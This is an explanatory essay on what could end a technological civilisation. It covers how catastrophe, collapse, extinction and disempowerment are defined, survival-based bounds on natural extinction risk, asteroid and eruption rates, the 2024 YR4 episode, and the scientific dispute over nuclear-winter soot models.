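# What could end an advanced technological civilisation, with or without AI

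## What counts as the end of a civilisation

A technological civilisation could end through a natural event such as an asteroid impact, through its own inventions, or through a slow loss of the institutions and machinery that keep its people alive. Researchers study these dangers as global catastrophic risks and existential risks, in a field that took shape in the early 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first human-made existential risk. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Such a reaction is physically impossible, but Bostrom argues that if nobody can yet rule a danger out, it is a real risk to the people who have to decide.

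Many disputes about what could end a civilisation arise from different meanings of "end". Two people may agree on the facts of a disaster, including the number of dead, but disagree on whether it ended civilisation, because one takes "end" to mean the death of everybody and the other takes it to mean the loss of states, electricity and science.

### Five different outcomes

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage worldwide. Cremer and Kemp (2024) note in *Democratising Risk* that most definitions refer to a large loss of life, such as 10% of humanity, which would be about 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive.

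Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the political, economic and technical capacity that sustains a civilisation. Many people may survive it. The collapse is recoverable if they or their descendants rebuild a comparable civilisation, even centuries later, and unrecoverable if nobody ever does. Extinction is the death of every human being. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the course of civilisation and never regain it.

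The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment because each needs its own evidence, and it is much easier to show that a technology could cause severe disruption than to show that it could kill everyone.

Example: a fungus destroys most of the world's wheat, rice and maize for five years running. Three billion people die of hunger and of fighting over food. Many governments fall, and power stations stop for want of staff and spare parts. Elsewhere, governments hand the rationing of food to an automated system. An observer in the sixth year would reach these verdicts:

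| Outcome | Verdict in year six | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Yes | 37.5% of humanity is dead, well above 10% |
| Recoverable collapse | Open | Whether enough states, grids and industries still work; if not, whether anyone rebuilds them |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Open | Whether every later attempt to rebuild fails |
| Extinction | No | Five billion people are alive |
| Permanent disempowerment | Open | Whether people can still overrule or replace the rationing system |

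Three of the five verdicts depend on events after year six. Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent in the way they can, in principle, count the dead. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a dictatorship that has taken over the world and whose technology makes it impossible to remove. Only the inner circle knows this, so the rest of humanity still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt, although the catastrophe has already happened. A claim that a disaster would be unrecoverable is therefore always a forecast about later generations, and it needs its own justification.

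### Lost potential, deaths or lost capacity

Bostrom defines existential risk by the future that a disaster would take away. In 2002 he sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). An existential risk is global and "terminal", with an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover. The word "terminal" has caused confusion because, as IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* explains, it also covers disasters that people survive.

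Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, tied the idea more closely to technology. His standard is "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity may die out before reaching it. It may survive but never reach it, because it permanently collapses, stops advancing, or endlessly collapses and rebuilds. It may reach maturity in a way that wastes most of the value it could have achieved. Or it may reach maturity successfully but later ruin its prospects.

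The severity of an event depends on whether it is measured by deaths or by lost capacity. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress, that would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, even if nobody died early and no institution failed. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be one of the worst events in history by number of deaths, but it would be endurable on Bostrom's definition if the survivors restored their civilisation within a century.

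Extinction alone might look like a cleaner test. Greaves finds it too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent worldwide tyranny, or a remnant population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds. It also needs repair on its own ground: humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count. She prefers a definition by expected value, the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Let V be the expected value of humanity's future before an event, V′ its expected value after the event, and V₀ its expected value if humanity died out at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

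V − V′ > α (V − V₀)

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and regards 50% as reasonable too.

Under the formula, a takeover can count as a catastrophe even if full recovery is still possible. In her example, a dictatorship will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1% chance of overthrowing it. If V is 100, V₀ is 0, life under the regime is worth 0, and a successful revolt would restore the full 100, then V′ is 1. The loss is 99, so the takeover passes the 90% test. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, it would be 100 before and after the takeover, and the takeover would not count as a catastrophe.

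### The dispute over "potential"

Both versions require somebody to decide which futures are valuable. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom and his successors have decided this for everyone. They trace the decision to transhumanism (the view that moving beyond present human biology is valuable), total utilitarianism (the view that the right act produces the greatest sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can decide what we ought to do now). Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. For someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality, a long future without industry need not be a disaster.

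Cremer and Kemp do not think a more abstract definition settles the matter. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then work out, in a "Long Reflection", what its potential is. They reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential that nobody has yet defined. They also object that the definitions do not specify how drastic a loss has to be, or how likely to be permanent, so two assessors with different values cannot reproduce each other's results. They recommend studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the ethics of both.

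Bostrom conceded in 2013 that what counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. His defence is that people who disagree about the best future can still agree that some futures would be terrible, such as one where a small population lives in misery in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused. He also argues that uncertainty about values gives us reason to keep our options open, which an existential catastrophe would prevent. Greaves adds that defining the catastrophe as extinction alone would not avoid the dispute, because philosophers also disagree about whether, and why, extinction would be bad.

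The defence holds for extinction and for most accounts of permanent tyranny. It is weak for stagnation, because listing a technological plateau beside extinction is a value judgement, even if describing one is not. Cremer and Kemp have the stronger argument on this point. They also point out that people want to keep only the good options open. The two sides differ less on procedure than their tone suggests, since Greaves also recommends separate and less value-laden studies of particular scenarios. A probability estimate should specify the outcome it covers. Newspapers have repeatedly reported Ord's figure of one in six for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower event.

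Other critics think that Bostrom's definition is too narrow. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that the definition should include genocide, because its perpetrators seek to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. Bostrom's 2002 grid classes genocide as terminal but local. The objection has force against anyone who takes "endurable" to mean tolerable, a reading Bostrom rejects. It gives less support to the separate claim that a genocide threatens the survival of civilisation worldwide.

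### Natural and human-made hazards

A natural hazard would exist without human activity, while a human-made hazard is one that human activity creates or greatly increases. The distinction matters because natural hazards have a much longer record. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, from which Bostrom infers that they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred years. Nuclear weapons have a record of about eighty years, and future technologies have no record. The review *Extinction of the human species* also separates the two kinds of threat, finding that extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely and that the uncertainty is far greater for human-made ones.

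Humans have survived a long record of natural disasters, but mostly as foragers, so that record gives no evidence that power grids and worldwide supply chains would survive the same events. Cremer and Kemp note that even moderate volcanic eruptions could have catastrophic effects by disrupting fragile infrastructure. Human choices therefore affect how much harm natural disasters do, and the International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) traces risk to the way societies invest in infrastructure, political systems, military capacity and technology.

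Disaster researchers handle this by splitting a risk into parts. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) expresses existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the external source of harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and the exposure is the contact between the two, including the people and systems within reach. In the crop example, the hazard is the fungus, the vulnerability is reliance on a few closely related plant varieties with little grain in store, and the exposure is everyone who lives on those cereals. The multiplication is schematic and has no units, but it shows that reducing one factor reduces the whole risk. If farmers grew only resistant varieties, even the most aggressive fungus would do little harm.

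Liu and colleagues use the scheme to criticise the habit of looking for single spectacular events. Distrust, absent institutions and a run of moderate shocks can together bring a society to the same end, though none of them would appear on a list of existential hazards.

### Four questions for every scenario

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) analyses a scenario by the critical systems it affects, the mechanisms that spread it around the world, and the failures to prevent or mitigate it. One scenario may involve several of each. Different scenarios share components, so protecting one critical system may help against several dangers.

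*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three steps. A danger starts to cause damage, then grows into a global catastrophe, then reaches everyone. There is a layer of defence against each step: prevention before the damage starts, response before it becomes global, and resilience, which keeps some people alive even in a global catastrophe.

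Together, the two schemes raise four questions: how the danger starts, how it becomes global, why the defences fail, and why recovery fails. The last needs a separate answer because, as Bostrom observes, one might expect people to rebuild even a completely collapsed civilisation eventually. Endless collapses are even harder to explain. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down global civilisation each time, too weak to kill everyone, and certain to return whatever the survivors had learned.

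The fungus might spread to three major cereals, and trade in seed and grain might carry it between continents. Inspectors would have no test for it, and governments would ban food exports before anyone had bred a resistant plant. So far, the scenario includes no reason why five billion people would never farm and build again, so it describes a global catastrophe and possibly a collapse, but not a permanent one.

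The same questions apply to permanent disempowerment, which can happen without an acute disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual transfer of authority, an erosion of human agency, and finally the loss of any realistic way to take that authority back. They insist that each step needs a separate argument, both on this path and on the violent ones.

### The chain as a product

Since each step can happen only if the one before it has happened, the probabilities multiply:

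P(end) = P(start) × P(global, given start) × P(no recovery, given global)

The assessor has to choose a period, such as a century, and an outcome. Here "end" means unrecoverable collapse. If the outcome is extinction instead, the last factor becomes the chance that the disaster reaches everyone. Defences have no separate factor because failed prevention raises the first factor, failed response raises the second, and failed resilience raises the third.

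If each of the three factors is 10%, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If better inspection of seed halves the chance of a start, the result falls to 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in two thousand. Quarantine that halves the second factor, or stores of seed and manuals that halve the third, would have the same effect, because halving any factor halves the product. An assessor can therefore look for the factor that is cheapest to halve.

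The rule applies to proportional reductions, not percentage points. Lowering a factor from 10% to 5% halves the result, while lowering one from 80% to 75% reduces it by only a sixteenth. The rule also assumes that a measure changes only one factor. A shared electricity network may support both quarantine and rebuilding, so protecting it would lower two factors at once.

Assessors often get the estimate wrong by overlooking the words "given global". The last factor has to describe survivors of a worldwide disaster, who have no undamaged neighbour to send help. An assessor who uses a failure rate from local disasters, say 1%, will produce an answer ten times too low.

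Bostrom stresses that a low probability estimate also depends on the soundness of the analysis behind it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning about the fungus contains a fundamental error, and that if it does, the true probability that civilisation ends is 20%. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%. This is three times the original 0.1%, and two thirds of it comes from the possible error.

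The most common mistake is to leave out the later factors by treating a large death toll as proof of collapse, or a collapse as proof of extinction. The Black Death meets most definitions of a global catastrophe, but the civilisations it struck survived. A collapse would leave groups of people living in many climates and in many different ways, and anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why every group would die. In the worked example, the probability of a start followed by a global catastrophe is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Reporting that 1% as the chance that civilisation ends assumes that recovery is impossible and overstates the danger tenfold.

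## Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards

Human extinction has never happened, so we can't directly count how often natural events cause it. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer an upper limit on that rate from the very long time humans have already survived. This method covers all natural hazards, including those that science has yet to discover. Adding up the chance that each known hazard kills everyone would leave the undiscovered ones out.

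### How survival limits the risk

If the annual chance of human extinction from all natural causes combined is a constant m, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − m)^T, which for small m is almost exactly e^(−mT). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting this long would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so a risk that high is not credible. If m were 1 in a million, the chance would be 82%, so our survival gives no reason to reject that value.

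Between these two values, the assessor has to decide how lucky humanity may have been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a survival chance of 10% for a moderately confident limit. Setting e^(−mT) equal to 0.1 gives

m = ln(10) / T = 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

or about 1 in 87,000 a year. For near certainty, they allow a survival chance of only one in a million. This replaces ln(10) with ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, and raises the limit to about 1 in 14,000 a year. A longer record lowers both limits in proportion.

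| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual limit (10% chance of survival) | Annual limit (one-in-a-million chance) | Limit per century (10% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 1,370 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

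Multiplying a small annual risk by 100 gives the risk over a century. A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year becomes 1 in 870, or about 0.115%.

The limit is an upper bound on the risk, so an estimate would be lower. Statisticians sometimes estimate the chance of a failure that has never occurred as 1/(3n), where n is the number of periods without one. For 200,000 years this gives 1 in 600,000 a year, about a seventh of the limit. The two-million-year record gives the lowest limit, but it shows only that some human species always survived, while several others died out.

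### Only survivors can count their survival

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the geological record makes the past look safer than it was, because people can study it only if their ancestors survived. In the paper's example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other 50 would have an eruption, and people would survive on five. Only five of the 55 planets with survivors, or 9%, would show an eruption in their rocks. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. The error is larger for deadlier events. If nobody can survive an event, no geologist will find evidence of it, however often it occurs.

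Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether this bias undermines their limit. They model a species that must acquire something, such as language or writing, before it can study its own past. If that takes a single lucky step that could come at any time, the bias is small, and even an extremely improbable step raises the limit only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that ever develop science must have done so quickly. If a species typically died out after 1,000 years and the step normally took a million, the typical successful species would find only about 1,000 years of history behind it, whereas we find 200,000.

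The test fails if science always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then have a long history, however great the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it rules out any chance of science developing earlier. They cite signs of art and advanced tools in Africa about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing of such behaviour varied, but it is weaker evidence that science could have developed so early.

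They also use evidence that depends much less on our own survival. The median hominin species (humans and their close extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years. If the risk was constant, that means an annual extinction rate of about 1 in 900,000. The highest fossil estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 560,000 a year for one species. Both rates are below the limit of 1 in 87,000.

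Estimating how often events that would destroy the whole planet occur requires different evidence. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the ages of planets. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that such events occur at most once in a billion years.

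Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record does not need correcting. He agrees that survivors see too few deadly events, but argues that survival is itself evidence that such events are rare, and that the two effects cancel. Suppose one theory gives an eruption a 50% chance and another gives it 10%, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. The chance that it happens and people survive is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 under the first theory and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the second. A geologist who finds evidence of the eruption should favour the first theory by five to one, just as an observer who was never at risk would, because the chance of survival is the same under both theories and cancels out.

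The main disagreement is whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas has the better argument, because a real geologist does not know the 50% in advance and has to infer it from all the available evidence, including survival. The answer makes little difference for natural extinction, because the limit needs no correction if Thomas is right and rises by less than a factor of two under the single-step model if he is wrong.

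### A record made mostly by foragers

A more serious objection is that the survival of foragers is weak evidence for the survival of an industrial society. The record of civilisation is too short to prove much either, as the same formula shows. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, which limits the annual risk of its natural end to 1 in 4,300, or 2.3% per century. Industrial society is about 200 years old, which limits its annual risk only to 1 in 87, or a 68% chance of collapse within a century. The 68% is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and it is so high only because a 200-year record is too short to rule out large risks.

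Modern conditions both raise and lower the risk. Eight billion people around the world are harder to wipe out than a few scattered bands, and they have medicine and stored food. But they depend on imported fertiliser and on power grids that a solar storm can disable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limit only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They note that an army might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, or that modern travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed local.

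The ancient record still limits plausible estimates of extinction risk. Anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern conditions made the old risk at least 14 times higher, or 870 times higher on the strictest limit. There is no comparable baseline for the collapse of an industrial society, so assessors have to examine each hazard separately.

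### How often each hazard occurs

In the table below, the rate for asteroids over 1 km comes from *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids that pass near Earth. The rate for magnitude-7 eruptions comes from *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compiled the others from earlier research. The chance per century is 1 − e^(−100/interval), which for long intervals is about 100 divided by the interval in years.

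| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km | 570,000–660,000 years | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Magnitude-7 eruption | At most a few hundred years | 28% if the interval is 300 years |
| Eruption over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000–1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, prolonged outpouring of lava) | 20–30 million years | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 |
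| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in a million |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

These are chances that an event happens, which is only the first factor in the chain.

### Asteroids

A large impact causes global harm when it throws up enough dust and sulphates to block sunlight, so that harvests fail far from the crater. An asteroid 1 km across may be too small to do this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts severe enough to disrupt photosynthesis significantly occur about once every 15 million years. The rate for asteroids over 5 km is also uncertain. *NEOMOD 3* cites earlier work that found 16 to 32 such impacts per billion years, or one every 31 to 63 million years, which is much rarer than the table suggests.

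The figure of 1 in 6,000 for asteroids over 1 km includes objects whose orbits astronomers already know. Decades of searching have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of those found is on course to hit Earth this century. If the undiscovered 5% have similar orbits, they carry about 5% of the original risk, so today's risk is 0.05 × 1/6,000, or 1 in 120,000. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) supports the assumption about orbits, although it analyses mostly smaller asteroids.

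Astronomers have found a much smaller share of the smaller objects. The same paper estimates that there are about 22,800 objects over 140 metres, of which 46% have been found. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) had put the share at 38% and projected that it would reach about 76% by the end of a five-year survey by NASA's NEO Surveyor mission. In the 2025 paper's simulation, each object has an annual impact chance of 4 in a billion, which for 22,800 objects means about one impact every 11,000 years. That rate is based on only three impacts among five million simulated objects, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An asteroid not much larger than 140 metres could devastate a region, but it would not block sunlight worldwide.

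### The case of 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. Its estimated diameter is about 61 metres (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*). An impact could have destroyed a city, but it could have led to a global catastrophe only by triggering a mistaken military response.

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). At this stage an assessor should have concluded that a miss was about 99% likely and that more observations were worth making.

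The estimate then rose to 3.1%, for an impact on 22 December 2032, because better observations had narrowed the range of positions the asteroid could be in on that date, and Earth was still within it. The estimate can rise in this way even if the asteroid is going to miss. In a simplified example, the possible positions form a strip 1.27 million km long and are all equally likely. Earth is 12,700 km wide, so the chance of impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the strip to 410,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance falls to zero.

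Extrapolating the rise from 1% to 3% on to 10% would have been a mistake. When the estimate is 3.1%, complete observations have a 96.9% chance of lowering it to zero and a 3.1% chance of raising it to 100%, so its expected value is still 3.1%. It made sense to plan early for damage to a region, but not for the end of civilisation.

Further observations soon ruled out an impact with Earth, but by June 2025 asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). The remaining danger was to satellites and any astronauts on the Moon, so assessors could already have ruled out the asteroid as a risk to civilisation.

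Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe asteroid 2024 YR4 again. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how a team found it with the James Webb Space Telescope during two brief opportunities in February 2026. Their measurements show that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon. Farnocchia reports that the measurements exclude any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years. The earlier estimate of a 3.1% chance of impact is consistent with this result, since about 97 of every 100 such warnings should end in a miss. The result does not change the risk from undiscovered asteroids.

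### Eruptions

Estimates of how often the largest eruptions occur disagree much more than those for asteroids. For eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an interval of 1.1 million years from research in 2004 and one of 17,000 years from Rougier and colleagues (2018). If the shorter interval is right, the survival limit of 1 in 87,000 per year implies that at most about 20% of these eruptions (17,000 divided by 87,000) can be deadly enough to end the species. The record of the genus *Homo* reduces that to 2%.

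Toba, in Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago and ejected roughly ten times the minimum for this class. Rougier and colleagues estimate that eruptions of its size occur between 60,000 and 6 million years apart on average, so the 17,000-year figure would exaggerate the risk of another eruption that large. Ćirković and colleagues wrote in 2010 that Toba had conceivably reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect evidence that makes this doubtful. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no population crash at the time. Some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, but they average over decades and could miss a short one.

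Magnitude-7 eruptions, such as that of Tambora in 1815, are smaller but much more frequent than supereruptions. An industrial society should expect to face one eventually and cannot prevent it. The sulphur particles from an eruption can cool the climate for several years. Once they fall out of the air, farming can resume if enough people and institutions have survived the resulting food shortage. An eruption's location can matter as much as its size. One near the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, or in Taiwan, a leading producer of semiconductors, could disrupt the world economy even if it barely affected the climate.

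### Exploding stars and the brightening Sun

A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy much of the ozone layer and expose life to ultraviolet radiation. No existing technology could prevent this, so the risk is low only because these explosions are rare. Astronomers can observe them in other galaxies, and Ćirković and colleagues note that this makes estimates of how often they occur less vulnerable to survivor bias than estimates from Earth's rocks.

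The Sun is slowly brightening and will make Earth too hot for human life in about a billion years. The formula with a constant annual risk does not work here because it would give each of those ten million centuries the same risk of 1 in ten million. The true risk is practically zero for this century and close to certain for the last, unless people have left Earth or found a way to shield it.

### Natural pandemics

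Humanity's survival so far is less reassuring about disease than about other natural hazards. When people lived in scattered bands, an infection could wipe out one band without reaching others or leaving any trace for archaeologists. Air travel has removed much of the protection that isolation gave, and a larger population has more contact with animals that carry unfamiliar diseases.

Disease is very unlikely to cause human extinction, because it would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and then kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. Epidemics that followed European colonisation killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, yet indigenous peoples survived. Among other species, infectious disease contributed to fewer than 4% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

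If a disease infected all eight billion people and killed 99.9% of them, industrial society would collapse without humanity coming close to extinction. The eight million survivors would far outnumber the people alive during most of human prehistory, but they would be scattered across the world and unable to keep today's power stations, ports and factories running.

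## Nuclear war and famine from blocked sunlight

Blast, heat and radiation from nuclear weapons kill people near the targets. Smoke from the burning cities may kill many more, by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists named this effect nuclear winter in the early 1980s, when their models of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union produced freezing temperatures in summer. Later studies moderated the most extreme predictions but still found catastrophic cooling, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

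Nuclear war could lead to famine through a chain of events. Warheads explode, cities burn, the fires produce soot, and some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, which is above the weather, so rain can't wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight, which cools the ground below. Crops fail, exporting countries keep their food, and people starve. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

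| Link | Measured | Modelled | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads used | Approximate size of arsenals | Little | How many a war would use, and against what |
| Cities burned | Fires in bombed cities of the Second World War | Spread of fire in modern cities | Effect of rubble and firefighting |
| Soot produced | Burnable material in US cities | Soot from each tonne of fuel | Fuel in most other cities |
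| Soot lofted | Smoke from large wildfires | Plumes over burning cities | Share that rain removes |
| Cooling | Cooling after eruptions | Cooling from soot | How closely the two compare |
| Crop loss | Harvests after eruptions | Yields of the main crops | How farmers would adapt |
| Lost trade | Export bans in past food crises | Food in each country without imports | Whether all trade would stop |
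| Famine | Present diets | Calories available per person | Who would receive the food |

Large eruptions and asteroid impacts enter this chain at the fifth link because they put sulphur or dust into the stratosphere without burning a city. Doubts about the first four links therefore do not apply to them. From the cooling onwards, the problem is much the same as after a nuclear war. After Tambora erupted in 1815, crops failed in New England, and farmers sold livestock they could no longer feed.

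### From warheads to soot

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, proposes four baseline war scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. According to the review, states would be more likely to use about half of their warheads than all of them, which was the assumption in some earlier studies.

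Researchers used to estimate how much material could burn by assigning 11 tonnes to each person in rich countries and half as much in poorer ones. For the United States, *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025) replaces those averages with a map divided into squares 250 metres wide, covering timber, bitumen, furniture, paper, plastics, cars and the fuel at petrol stations and refineries.

A rough calculation shows how the soot estimates work. A Hiroshima-sized bomb of 15 kilotons burns about 13 square kilometres. If 40,000 people live on each square kilometre, with 5.5 tonnes of burnable material per person, and 2% of that material becomes soot, one bomb produces 13 × 40,000 × 5.5 × 0.02 = 57,200 tonnes of soot, and 100 bombs produce 5.7 million tonnes. If rain removes 20% of the soot as it rises, 4.6 million tonnes remain. Nobody has measured what share of the material becomes soot in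 a burning modern city.

How high the soot rises depends on the kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge into a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the conditions for a firestorm that researchers derived from the Second World War: at least 1.3 square kilometres on fire, half the buildings burning at once, at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, and light winds. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills.

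### Where the models part

Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, found that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on subtropical cities would cool the climate for years. Those bombs would have less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals at the time. In 2014, Mills and colleagues used a newer climate model to simulate a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs. They assumed 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13.5 km and found that average temperatures would be the coldest in 1,000 years.

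Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory, reached the opposite conclusion for the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireball and the fire as well as the climate. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

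Both groups used the same climate model. When the Los Alamos group started it with 5 million tonnes of soot at the height that earlier studies had used, they found similar cooling. The dispute is therefore about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

They differ first over fuel. The Los Alamos group modelled a suburb of Atlanta, partly because they had good data for it and partly because they did not want to target a foreign city. Robock and two co-authors calculated that this suburb held 1.4 kg of fuel per square metre, far too little for a firestorm. Estimates for the main Indian and Pakistani targets run from 126 to 945 kg. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group reran the model with more fuel. According to Hess, 72 times as much fuel produced only about six times as much soot, because the fire ran short of oxygen.

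In their reply, the Los Alamos team conceded that the original simulation did not produce a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in South Asian cities because concrete buildings would collapse into smouldering rubble. Robock and his co-authors also objected that the simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes, while the real firestorms burned for hours. The Los Alamos team answered that paper and other light materials burn first and produce most of the soot that can rise.

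A stronger objection is that the Los Alamos simulations used dry, stable air. When damp air rises in a plume, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. The Los Alamos group replied that condensation also brings rain, which washes soot out, and that the question needs more research. Later plume simulations suggest that a relative humidity of about 50% is enough for a firestorm to carry soot into the stratosphere, and most of the world is at least that humid for most of the year.

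A different weakness of the study by Mills and colleagues is that it did not simulate any fires. It based the amount and height of the soot on earlier estimates and assumed that rain would remove 20% of it. The Los Alamos model also assumes that all the burned carbon becomes soot. This exaggerates the danger, because by the group's own account it overstates the soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), which combines a detailed model of fire plumes with a global climate model, helps to explain why the two groups disagree. According to ZME Science's summary, the study found that fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. The cooling therefore depends heavily on the density of fuel, and a fire modelled on an Atlanta suburb would poorly represent one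 in central Karachi.

Wildfires are the best direct evidence that smoke can reach the stratosphere. Yulsman, in *Nuclear Winter Researcher*, describes how smoke from the 2017 British Columbia fires rose into the stratosphere and circled the globe, with some still visible to satellites eight months later. Recent fires of this kind sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. Five million tonnes is 250 times as much, so the wildfires show that smoke can rise this high but not how much soot a burning city would send up.

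On this evidence, significant cooling after a war that burned many dense cities is a serious possibility, though nobody can give it a reliable probability. The Los Alamos result does not rule it out, because the simulated air was dry. The published study also covered only 15-kiloton bombs, so it is weak evidence about a war between the United States and Russia. However, Reisner later told a seminar that he could not produce a simulated firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago with a 100-kiloton bomb either, which is a reason to doubt the largest soot estimates.

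The National Academies did not choose between the groups. Their committee ran no models of its own and did not link its four war scenarios to particular outcomes. It identified what would settle the dispute: maps of urban fuel, measurements of soot from real fires, plume models that include moisture, and climate simulations that start the soot at many heights.

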